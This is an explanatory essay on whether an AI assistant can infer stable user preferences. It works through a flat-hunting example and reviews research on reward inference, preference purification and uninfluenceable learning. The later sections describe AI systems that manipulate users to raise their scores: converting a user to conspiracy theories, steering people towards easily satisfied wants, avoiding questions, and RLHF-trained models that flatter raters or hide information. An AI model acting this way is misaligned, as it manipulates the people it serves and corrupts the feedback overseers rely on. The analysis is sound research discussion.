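Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of unstable answer need different treatment, in reply to the objection that the instability is all noise that better statistical models could absorb. They say developers should discard a non-attitude, because it contains no information about what the rater values, but can learn something from a constructed preference if they keep track of which wording produced it. They add that inconsistent raters were systematically more lenient about harm, whereas random noise should not shift ratings in one direction.

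The first part of this reply seems right to me in principle, but it requires developers to tell the two kinds apart.

They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data, and their classification relied on the topic of the conversation. The claim about leniency depends on measured variation within themes, and some of that variation may come from people who distinguish more finely between requests.

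Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and the type of content. This makes it unlikely that a few careless people explain all the inconsistency, but a generally careful person can still rate a greeting carelessly. The classification would count a careless low score for a perfectly good "Hi there!" as a non-attitude, and a careless high score for a broken reply as an artefact. The 25 non-attitudes could therefore include many careless ratings.

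*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this over a longer period, inviting 530 of PRISM's participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model to adapt to each person's old ratings and another on everyone's ratings pooled together. Participants preferred both to a generic model, so the old ratings must have captured something that lasted. But the personalised model did only marginally better than the pooled one.

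If people had strong, lasting individual tastes in chatbot replies, we might expect personalisation to help more. But the training method may have failed to learn those tastes from the roughly 46 ratings the average participant gave. Or people may mostly like the same things, in which case their preferences could be perfectly stable and leave little to personalise. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model play the part of each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but matched individual judgments far less often than people repeated their own.

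Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers measure consistency by repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. For important datasets, they also recommend rewording some items to see whether the answers change.

They don't think developers should throw away every answer that varies. They regard choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that a developer can defensibly use. Two choices by someone with that preference would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a single retest would look little better than a coin toss. If the user picks flat B on three days out of four, the assistant has some evidence that she leans towards B, but it still needs to find out whether the fourth answer was a slip or whether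 she answered differently because that was the only day it opened with the map.

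## Whether the stable part can be separated from the occasion

In the example with three flats, the values v(A), v(B) and v(C) were given. A real assistant would have to infer them from what the user does. Suppose it has unusually good information and can measure how strongly she favours one flat over another in each conversation. When the conversation opens with the map, she favours A by 3 points, and when it opens with the photographs, she favours B by 1. The assistant's task is to work out which flat she favours apart from the effect of either opening.

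### One set of choices, many explanations

The formula V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S) doesn't settle this. Pick any amount c(x) for each flat, add it to the stable part and subtract it from the effect of the occasion:

V(x, S) = [v(x) + c(x)] + [θ × g(x, S) − c(x)]

The total stays the same on every occasion, so every choice stays the same too. All of these accounts fit what the assistant measured:

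| What she brings | Effect of the map | Effect of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A by 1 | 2 points towards A | 2 points towards B |
| Favours A by 3 | None | 4 points towards B |
| Favours B by 1 | 4 points towards A | None |
| Favours B by 5 | 8 points towards A | 4 points towards A |

More conversations won't narrow the list. If the assistant tries a video tour, it learns one more total but has one more unknown effect to explain. If it repeats the map and the photographs many times, her random slips will average out and it will know the two totals more exactly, but it still won't know how to divide them.

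The assistant therefore has to assume something about the occasions. It could treat one opening as neutral, but then A is ahead by 3 if that opening is the map, and B is ahead by 1 if it is the photographs. It could instead assume that the effects of different openings cancel out over many conversations, but the average depends on how often each opening occurs. With equal numbers of each, A is ahead by 1. With nine sets of photographs for every map, the average is (3 − 9) / 10, or −0.6, and B is ahead.

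A limit on the size of the effects would help more. If no opening can shift the gap by more than 2 points, the only gap that fits both measurements is 1 point in favour of A. If the limit is 4, she could favour anything from B by 1 to A by 3. Even the claim that she already preferred A to the small, distant flat C depends on some limit. Without one, she might have favoured C all along, and every opening so far might have put her off it.

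Researchers can also assume that context effects take a particular form. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, for example, model shoppers who give extra weight to whichever features differ most from the average of the options on offer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that anyone who accepts this model and sees enough of a shopper's choices can recover the weights she would have used without the distortion. But the claim that those weights are her true valuations is an assumption of the model.

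### What she wants and how she decides

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her policy is what she does in every possible situation. They assume the learning system already has her whole policy, so observing her further would add no information.

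Even then, any reward function at all fits her behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any reward function, imagine a planner that ignores it and always produces the policy she actually follows. Suppose the user takes A after the map and B after the photographs. Her choices fit all of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Flat A | Well after the map, badly after the photographs |
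| Flat B | Well after the photographs, badly after the map |
| Whatever she picks on each occasion | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |
| Anything except what she picks | As badly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit, doesn't eliminate the strange ones at the bottom of the table. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. But given the policy, a programmer needs only a few more lines to write the last three explanations. For the perfect decider, she would write "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" and "pick the highest score". These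 explanations are therefore about as short as any that fits can be.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Someone who maximises a set of scores behaves exactly like someone who minimises the same scores with their signs reversed. The second description adds only two minus signs to the program, so it is almost as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an arbitrary number seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It also has to choose between human judgements of rationality, which vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, but both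 assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

The familiar ambiguities in reward functions are less serious. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing that matters, and a learner can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But if the learner doesn't know how rational the person is, watching her in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the learner does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

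Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. In the flats example, such assumptions would easily rule out the last three rows of the table, because nobody seriously thinks the user is trying to end up in the wrong flat. But the first two rows both describe an ordinary person who gets carried away by what she sees first, and common sense doesn't obviously favour either.

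### What researchers have added

Looking at how a person decides could supply some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat it. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could see whether her algorithm estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. However, we would need to know that the part labelled "probability of winning" represented that probability, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that inferring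 what she wants from that already relies on normative assumptions.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses another approach, which is to learn how people decide from cases where we already know what they want. Household energy may be such a case. Infante and colleagues note that competing suppliers sell the same energy at different tariffs, and that buyers often fail to choose the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Few people would object to calling this a mistake. An assistant could study a user's mistakes with tariffs and correct for them when she chooses a flat, provided that she makes the same kind of mistake in both. Her choice of flat can't test this assumption either. The assumption matters because estimates of what people want can go badly wrong when the model of how they decide is inaccurate, as *Supervised Reward Inference* also points out.

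Economists who study decisions over time have the same problem with an extra unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes behaviour as the product of a person's rewards, her beliefs about what will happen and how much she discounts the future. In the models it reviews, the choice probabilities reveal only the difference in total value between two options:

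log(probability of A / probability of B) = Q(A) − Q(B)

Here Q is an option's value to the user now plus the value she expects to follow from it. If she picks B three times out of four, Q(B) is higher than the other option's Q by log 3, or about 1.1. That same difference could arise because she loves space, because she believes the train will usually take less than 50 minutes, or because she gives little thought to how she will feel in her tenth week of commuting.

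Researchers can infer either beliefs or rewards from people's choices if they make an assumption about the other. For example, if they assume that a tennis player wants to win, they can learn about her beliefs from her serves, with some restrictions on the form those beliefs take. To learn about rewards, they can assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Neither assumption is safe for someone who has never commuted for 50 minutes.

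*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It models a person who starts out choosing badly and improves. In one version, she has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, she gradually comes to choose better options more often than worse ones. The paper proves that some methods of inferring her reward function have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The model resembles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, but it assumes that practice brings people closer to something they already wanted, which is what the market experiments were trying to test.

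*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticizes standard methods for treating the user as an all-knowing oracle, when she may be a learner who has false beliefs and updates more on feedback she likes. It adapts techniques for tampering with a learner's rewards to diagnose such biases. Experiments of this kind can show much more about how a user reacts than observation can. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result already covers her behaviour in every situation, including any an experimenter could create. An experiment can show that photographs move the user 4 points towards B compared with the map, but she may have been 4 points too far from B before she saw them.

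She may still have a preference between the flats. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a true reward function exists and show that it can't be identified from behaviour alone.

### Treating context effects as mistakes

Many economists have tried to use a theory of error to supply the missing assumption. They want to judge whether a policy makes people better off by their own standards, which is difficult if people's choices change with the layout of a shop. They usually assume that each person has coherent underlying preferences, treat the effect of the layout as a mistake, and work out what she would have chosen without that mistake. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Sunstein and Thaler, who popularised "nudges", describe the mistakes as decisions people would not have made with full attention, complete information,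 unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues object that we often can't tell from this description which choice was the mistake. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It is hard to think of a good reason for this gap, but that doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

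They also ask whether a perfect reasoner would have the preferences that purification needs. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and access to every published fact about cake and fruit. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing he cares about determines how to weigh one against the other, his intelligence won't produce an answer. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Similarly, a user whose tastes allow any rate between 1 and 1.5 minutes per square metre could reason perfectly and still choose A after the map and B after the photographs.

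If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and nobody could say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside psychological shells. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by describing how the display directs his attention. Adding that one way of distributing attention is correct doesn't improve the explanation. Identifying the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking isn't enough either, because no one has shown that such thinking produces complete and consistent preferences by itself.

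Even a careful statistical method has this problem. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They propose estimating how far the patient's answers distort probabilities and exaggerate losses, then removing both effects. Infante and colleagues reply that people who answer this way haven't necessarily misunderstood the odds. Someone who has just been told that an outcome has a 1% chance will presumably say 1% if asked. Infante and colleagues don't object to using the method to make inconsistent answers usable, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody claims to have found preferences that were hidden in the patient. An assistant could do the same with the flats, but it should tell the user that it has chosen a rate for her.

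### The replies

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three criticisms he finds in a paper by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they answer two of his suggestions for finding out what people really prefer, and acknowledge that he doesn't accept the whole approach they criticise.

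One suggestion is to present the options without bias when asking people what they prefer. But Infante and colleagues point to preference reversals, in which people choose one option yet put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

Hausman also suggests using Joe's regret as evidence of what he prefers. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, it seems reasonable to say that he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answer that Joe may feel regret when he is looking at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry. In the cafeteria, he might equally regret having brought too little money for cake. He values health, small pleasures, willpower and spontaneity in both places but weighs them differently. To favor how he weighs them at the mirror, we need a reason to trust that weighting more than the one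 he makes in the cafeteria.

This reply is strong when a person's regrets point both ways, but weaker when they all point one way, as they might if Joe regretted the cake every evening for years and never regretted the fruit. Infante and colleagues show that we have no general reason to expect a hidden preference behind every inconsistent choice. They don't show that there is never one, and they accept that energy customers want to pay less.

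A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent, and so without an account of how a hidden reasoner thinks. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. But the user's answers would be equally coherent at 1.1 or 1.4 minutes per square metre, so the assistant can't determine which flat to recommend from coherence alone. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* treats whether informed preferences exist and whether they can be reconstructed as separate issues. An assistant needs them to exist and to be possible to reconstruct.

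### Keeping only the rankings that never reverse

An assistant could also stop looking for v and use only the choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They describe each choice by the available options and the "ancillary conditions", features of the occasion that may affect behaviour but the analyst considers irrelevant to what is better for the person. The opening map or photographs would be ancillary conditions.

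By this rule, A and B rank above C, because the user never takes C when she could have either of them. A and B stay unranked against each other, because she takes A after one opening and B after another. It doesn't matter how we divide her choices between v and the context, since the rule doesn't use v. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim presents this as an advantage, because the method needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Under weak assumptions, the ranking contains no cycles, and Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion ranks more pairs without overruling some of the person's choices.

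Two options can be unranked without being equally good. The user never takes flat D, the one on the noisy road, when A is available, even though D is unranked against B and B is unranked against A. With the rule, the assistant would therefore have noticed a problem when two conversations led her from A to B and then from B to D.

It also leaves less of a ranking as the assistant considers more occasions. Suppose that the user ranks the four flats as follows in four conversations:

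| Opening added | Her order after that opening | Pairs still ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A, B, D, C | 6 of 6 |
| Photographs | B, A, D, C | 5 |
| Noise from B's neighbours | A, D, B, C | 4 |
| False claim that C is five minutes from work | C, A, B, D | 1 |

Each new opening can remove a ranking but can never add one. An assistant will treat all six pairs as settled if the map is the only opening it has tried. With enough openings, it may have no rankings left to report.

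A single slip can also remove a ranking. If the user taps C by accident when A is on the screen, A no longer ranks above C, because she has chosen C with A available. Raters who score the same reply differently would soon lose most of their rankings this way. The assistant could ignore choices that she makes less than 5% of the time, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

The obvious remedy for the last row of the table is to exclude conversations in which the assistant misled her. Bernheim and Rangel allow something like this. As Infante and colleagues describe their approach, an analyst can delete "suspect" choices, made in conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her decision. Without the false claim, A, B and D all rank above C again.

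Excluding a lie is easy to defend, but excluding the photographs is harder. They draw the user's attention to the living rooms and away from the journey, which could count as impairing her attention. If the assistant excludes them, she never chooses B over A, and A wins. But the map draws her attention to the journey and away from the rooms. If the assistant excludes the map and the opening about B's neighbours, B wins. We can't tell from her choices which kind of attention is impaired. Someone has to judge how a person ought to look at a flat, and this brings back the question of which opening is neutral.

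Deciding what counts as the same option requires a similar judgement. Infante and colleagues cite Bacharach's point that a theorist may see one piece of cake in two positions where Joe sees "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back", and nothing in decision theory makes the theorist right. Other features of an occasion are harder to dismiss than a cake's position. Suppose the user chooses B when the assistant mentions that her sister lives nearby, and A when it doesn't. If she had forgotten this, the reminder gave her a reason to prefer B, and it would be odd to treat it as irrelevant.

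The assistant could let the user decide which openings to trust. Infante and colleagues expect this to fail for Joe, because his idea of which setting shows his true self may itself depend on where he is when asked. The same may be true of the user, but the assistant can check by asking her after the map, and again on another day after the photographs, whether she would rather choose a flat with the journey or the rooms in mind. If she says the journey both times, the assistant has a reason from her to recommend A. If her answer matches whichever opening she has just seen, the assistant can still rule out C but must leave A and B unranked.

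## Whether a target free of the assistant's influence remains

Suppose the user picks flat A after the map and flat B after the photographs, and trusts whichever opening she has just seen. Perhaps she really wants one of the flats and the assistant can't tell which. Or perhaps she has no preference between them until the assistant's question gives her one. The argument that the assistant has nothing to find goes like this:

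1. An uninfluenced target is what the user would want without the assistant's influence.
2. A constructed preference has no content until some occasion forms it.
3. The assistant's question is such an occasion.
4. So on that question, there is no uninfluenced target.

If the argument works, the assistant can't claim to have found out which flat she wanted, but she also can't complain that it led her away from the flat she wanted.

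### Testing the steps

A constructed preference can have content before any occasion forms it. The user's tastes may favour flat A before she has compared it with flat B, just as 17 × 24 is 408 before anyone multiplies. The claim that such a preference has no content until it is formed holds only when her values, tastes and habits leave the ranking open.

There is some direct evidence that the wording of a question can shape the answers an AI system learns from. Learning systems assume a formula for how people compare two pieces of behaviour. Under one formula, people favour the behaviour that does more to raise the total reward they can expect. Under another, they favour the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour, which researchers call having less regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to bring people's answers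 closer to one formula or the other by rewording the question. The wording that favoured expected reward led to a better learned reward function, but the wording that favoured regret did not do so consistently.

But the user may already have a preference when the assistant asks. She may have settled on B last week while talking about living rooms with her sister. Most tastes began on some occasion. Someone may drink her coffee black because an office once ran out of milk, but an assistant can still discover that she likes it black. The argument works only if the assistant's question is the first occasion that settles the matter.

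The phrase "what the user would want" is also ambiguous. If it means a ranking she already holds, the argument succeeds wherever her tastes don't determine the ranking and nothing else has settled it yet. If it means the ranking she would have formed without the assistant, the conclusion doesn't follow. The assistant's question formed this preference, but something else might have formed one instead, and there may be a fact about which flat she would then have wanted.

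### What she would have decided without the assistant

Suppose that without the assistant, the user would have phoned a friend who hates trains and then chosen A. Someone who believes in discovery could say that A is therefore the target, because the photographs the assistant shows her can't change what she would have chosen without it.

The facts may not be so definite. If chance decided whether she phoned this friend or one who loves giving parties, the target is only a probability, perhaps 60% that she would choose A and 40% that she would choose B. Or she might have put off the decision until both flats had gone. Then there is a fact about what would have happened, but it doesn't include a preference between the flats.

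Even if there is a definite fact about what she would have chosen without the assistant, it depends on the context in which she chose. She might have used a listings site that opened with photographs of the living rooms, and chosen B. Removing the assistant leaves every other influence in place, including that of the landlords who picked those photographs to let their flats. Anyone who uses the phone call as the standard needs a reason to prefer it to the listings site.

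Economists and lawyers have had a similar argument about nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any of them. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2017), Sunstein accepts that this test is fairly clear when a nudge helps people act on a preference they already have, but ambiguous when they would be happy with the results of either of two nudges, or when their later preference comes from the nudge itself. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a passage in which Sunstein concedes that people who design such nudges can't claim merely to be carrying out what the choosers wanted beforehand.

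Sugden, a critic of preference purification, replied that Thaler and Sunstein had switched between two interpretations of their test. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of his reply, he argues that if people's preferences depend on the context, we can't use them to judge which context to adopt. The user, who trusts whichever opening she has just seen, would probably agree with her friend after the phone call. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* likewise argues that purified preferences can't be the standard for nudges if people construct their preferences when they choose, and defends a different standard.

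There may still be good reasons to prefer the phone call. The friend knows her well and earns nothing from the lease, and she chose to ask this friend. These reasons suggest that talking to the friend is a good way to decide, but they don't show that she wanted A before the call.

A comparison with life without the assistant can serve the more modest purpose of measuring influence. Carroll and colleagues count an AI system as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This can show that the assistant made a difference, but not that she would have been better off without it. Kanwal and Tran think the right comparison depends on the setting. They suggest comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's, and add that doing nothing is a poor standard when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

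### A target the assistant cannot move

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use what would have happened as a target that no action can change. They imagine telling an AI system to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes down and puts in an envelope. The system can't influence the target if the envelope was sealed an hour ago, but if someone will fill the envelope an hour from now, the system can write the reward function itself. If the target is instead what someone would have written had the system never been switched on, the system gains nothing by writing its own, because this doesn't change what that person would have written.

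Uninfluenceable learning requires a rule that gives, for each possible world, the probability that each reward function is the right one. Suppose the assistant considers four worlds equally likely: the user would choose A after either opening, B after either opening, A after the map and B after the photographs, or B after the map and A after the photographs. It treats whatever she says as right. If it opens with the map and she says A, it concludes that A is right, so the rule must make A certain in every world that is still possible, including the one where she would have chosen B after the photographs. But if it had opened with the photographs and she had said B, that world would also have been possible, and the rule would have had to make B certain in it. A and B can't both be certain in the same world, so no such rule matches this way of learning.

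To avoid the contradiction, Armstrong and colleagues choose a default policy, which is a fixed way of acting, and take the target to be what the learning process would have concluded if the system had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h), summed over every h

Here R is a reward function, μ is one way the world might be, π is the default policy and h is a possible record of the conversation. P(h | π, μ) is the chance of that record if the system follows the default in that world, and P(R | h) is the probability that the original learning process would then give to R. The user's target depends on the default like this:

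| How she would answer | Default: map | Default: photographs | Default: toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after either | A | A | A |
| B after either | B | B | B |
| A after the map, B after the photographs | A | B | Even odds |
| B after the map, A after the photographs | B | A | Even odds |

The assistant can't change any entry in this table by what it says to her. But if her answer depends on the opening, whoever chooses the default also chooses her flat. The formula doesn't require her to have had a preference beforehand, or even to have been consulted. A rule that the right flat is the one with the lower street number would also be beyond the assistant's influence. So a target can be free of that influence without being anything the user wants.

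The experiments in the paper depend on the choice of default in the same way. The child who asks a parent for career advice moves around a small grid, where becoming a banker is worth 10 points and becoming a doctor is worth 1. Each step subtracts 0.1. The researchers' default is to ask the mother, so they count her answer as correct. When each parent is equally likely to give either answer, an ordinary learning agent asks the father because he is closer. Its expected score is 5.2, but it scores only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. Asking the father would have been correct if he had been the default, and nothing in the set-up makes either parent a better judge of careers.

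An assistant with an uninfluenceable target might also have to override what the user now wants. Suppose the default is to show the map first, but the assistant opens with the photographs and she asks for flat B. If the assistant is confident that she would have chosen flat A after seeing the map, its target is still A, and it would have to steer her away from the flat she is asking for and towards one she has never preferred.

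Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker requirement. A learning process is "unriggable" if no action changes the result the system should expect. When the assistant considers all four rows of the table equally likely, either opening has a 50% chance of leading to A, so it can't deliberately steer her towards either flat. But in the bottom two rows, its opening still determines which flat she picks. And an assistant that has helped thousands of people look for flats may no longer consider the rows equally likely, in which case it might be able to steer her.

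They conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the system can almost certainly rig it. To prevent this, designers have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as "a parent". In the case of the flats, designers would have to specify what counts as deciding alone and which friend the user would have phoned.

### What her basic values rule out

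The default makes no difference in the top two rows of the table, or in any comparison that her basic values settle. If every honest opening leaves A and B above the small, distant flat C, the assistant doesn't need to decide whether the friend or the listings site is the better standard, because the result is the same under both.

The argument against a target free of the assistant's influence narrows that target but doesn't eliminate it. The user may have no ranking of flats A and B for the assistant to discover, but C is worse than both whatever the assistant asks. The assistant's target is therefore a set of acceptable flats. It would fail her by recommending C, but not merely by recommending A or B.

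The choices that remain open can still matter a lot. Flat B adds 25 minutes to her journey each way, or about 183 hours over a year of 220 working days. If her values permit either flat, the assistant's choice of opening can lead her to accept those extra hours without going against anything she cared about beforehand. The open choices may include some of the biggest decisions in her life, because those are the kind Slovic had in mind.

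Influence within these limits also adds up across people. If an assistant shows photographs first to a million users whose values permit either kind of flat, many more of them may end up living far from work, even though each user's flat fits her values. Kanwal and Tran cite a study of creative work in which access to generative AI improved individuals' work but reduced the variety across the group.

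### Changing a preference and forming one

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of AI systems that affect what people want, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each possible next situation and a single reward function that scores the results. A DR-MDP adds the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another.

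Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them once he believed in them. Before he believes, he gives −100 to being shown a theory and 10 to being left alone. Afterwards, he gives 100 to each new theory. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 points, while converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at each step will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and can't change back. If her long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

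They compared eight rules for deciding whose scores should count, and found a problem with each:

| What the system maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| Scores by the person's preferences at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Scores by the preferences she ends up with | Ignores all her earlier objections, so even a single step of manipulation can pay |
| Scores by the preferences she starts with | Can lock them in, or pursue an ambition she will hate once she achieves it |
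| Scores by the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Scores at each moment, using only actions that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Only the next score | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| Scores by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can move her away from it |
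| Results that all her possible preferences rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues use a version of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him to write poetry even after he comes to hate it.

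Another of their examples suggests that no formula based only on the scores could always get the answer right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has done so, she is energetic and wants it to continue. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so a formula based only on the scores must treat both cases alike. But many people would side with the energetic Diana and the unconverted Bob.

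These very simple examples show that each of the eight rules fails in at least one case, but they don't show that every possible rule must fail. But the researchers gave the system complete knowledge of everyone's preferences, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

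Bob and Diana had preferences before the system did anything, but the user choosing between flats may not have. A DR-MDP assigns a complete reward function to every cognitive state, including a person's initial one. Carroll and colleagues informally define that function as what the best available learning technique would find if applied to the person in that state. For this user, applying the technique means asking her about the flats, and the question would then help produce the "initial" preference it was supposed to measure.

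Suppose the map would lead her to want A and the photographs would lead her to want B, and that she would then score her options like this:

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Staying where she is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the map | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| After the photographs | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

In the first case, she already has the preferences in the bottom row and would take B without help. The assistant opens with the map, and she takes A instead. She loses 5 points by her old scores, because she gives up an 8 for a 3, but gains 6 by her new scores. Her old preference still gives her a reason to object. The most cautious of the eight rules, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, would forbid the assistant to open with the map, because she would be worse off by one set of scores than if it had done nothing.

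Now imagine that she had no preference between A and B, and would have stayed where she was without the assistant. There are no old scores for the two flats, so the rows in the table are the only basis for judging the result. A and B score higher than staying in both rows, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to lead her to either one. It can't choose between them, because A scores higher in the top row and B scores higher in the bottom row. It does rule out C, which scores lower than staying in both rows. The rule may therefore be too strict to let the assistant change an existing preference. If the assistant would form a new one, the rule can keep the result within the limits set by her basic values, but it gives no guidance within those limits.

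Giving her equal starting scores for A and B wouldn't fill the gap, because having no ranking isn't the same as being indifferent.

The same gap affects a test from the philosophy of nudging that Carroll and colleagues discuss. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that this can mislead us when the nudge manipulated people into agreeing, and proposed that they should endorse it both before and after. The additional test works well for Bob, because he objects beforehand. The flat-hunter would be happy after either opening, but beforehand she has no preference between the flats that we could use to decide which opening to endorse.

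### Rewarding an assistant for her later satisfaction

Rewarding the assistant for how happy people are with the result can teach it to influence their choices, even if they would be happy either way. Suppose its developer asks the user to rate her flat a month after she moves in and trains the assistant to get high ratings. If opening with the map leads her to choose A and rate it 10, while opening with the photographs leads her to choose B and rate it 8, the assistant will learn to open with the map. It doesn't need to intend to influence her, because training reinforces whichever opening tends to come before high ratings.

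The extra 2 points don't show that A is better for her, because she gives the 10 when she wants A and the 8 when she wants B. When she wants B, she would give A only 3. Carroll and colleagues point out that comparing scores across different states of the same person is contentious, and that even defenders of such comparisons would need a very accurate way of learning the scores.

The assistant also has an incentive to form whichever preference is easiest to satisfy. Suppose several people have applied for flat A, so she has a 60% chance of getting it and a 90% chance of getting B. If missing the flat she wants earns no points, opening with the map now earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, and opening with the photographs earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The assistant will open with the photographs and lead her to want B because other people applied for A, although nothing about her has changed.

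This incentive also applies beyond the limits set by her basic values. Suppose a third opening, full of stories about people who couldn't find anywhere to live, would make her so grateful for any flat that she would give C a 9. If C is always available, this opening is worth 9 points, more than the 7.2 from the photographs. The assistant would score highest by lowering her expectations until she was pleased with C, even though after either of the other openings she would rate C below staying where she is.

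An assistant can sometimes score higher by its own reckoning if it doesn't ask. In one version of the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would say "doctor", the career worth only 1 point. The agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asks, so it avoids both parents and goes straight for the banker's money. This gives it 4.9 points by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the correct standard. An assistant could similarly avoid asking about spare rooms if it expected the question to make the user want something that few flats have.

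Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the rule that uses the preferences people end up with, because raters compare replies after reading them. Training may then teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. RLHF usually improves one reply at a time, which reduces the incentive to plan persuasion over many replies. But a single reply can change the opinion the rater uses to judge it.

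A developer could try to protect Bob by scoring everything by his initial preferences. In the flats example, this would stop the assistant from talking the user into C if she already ranked it last. But it gives no score for leading her to A or B, because she had no preference between them at the start.

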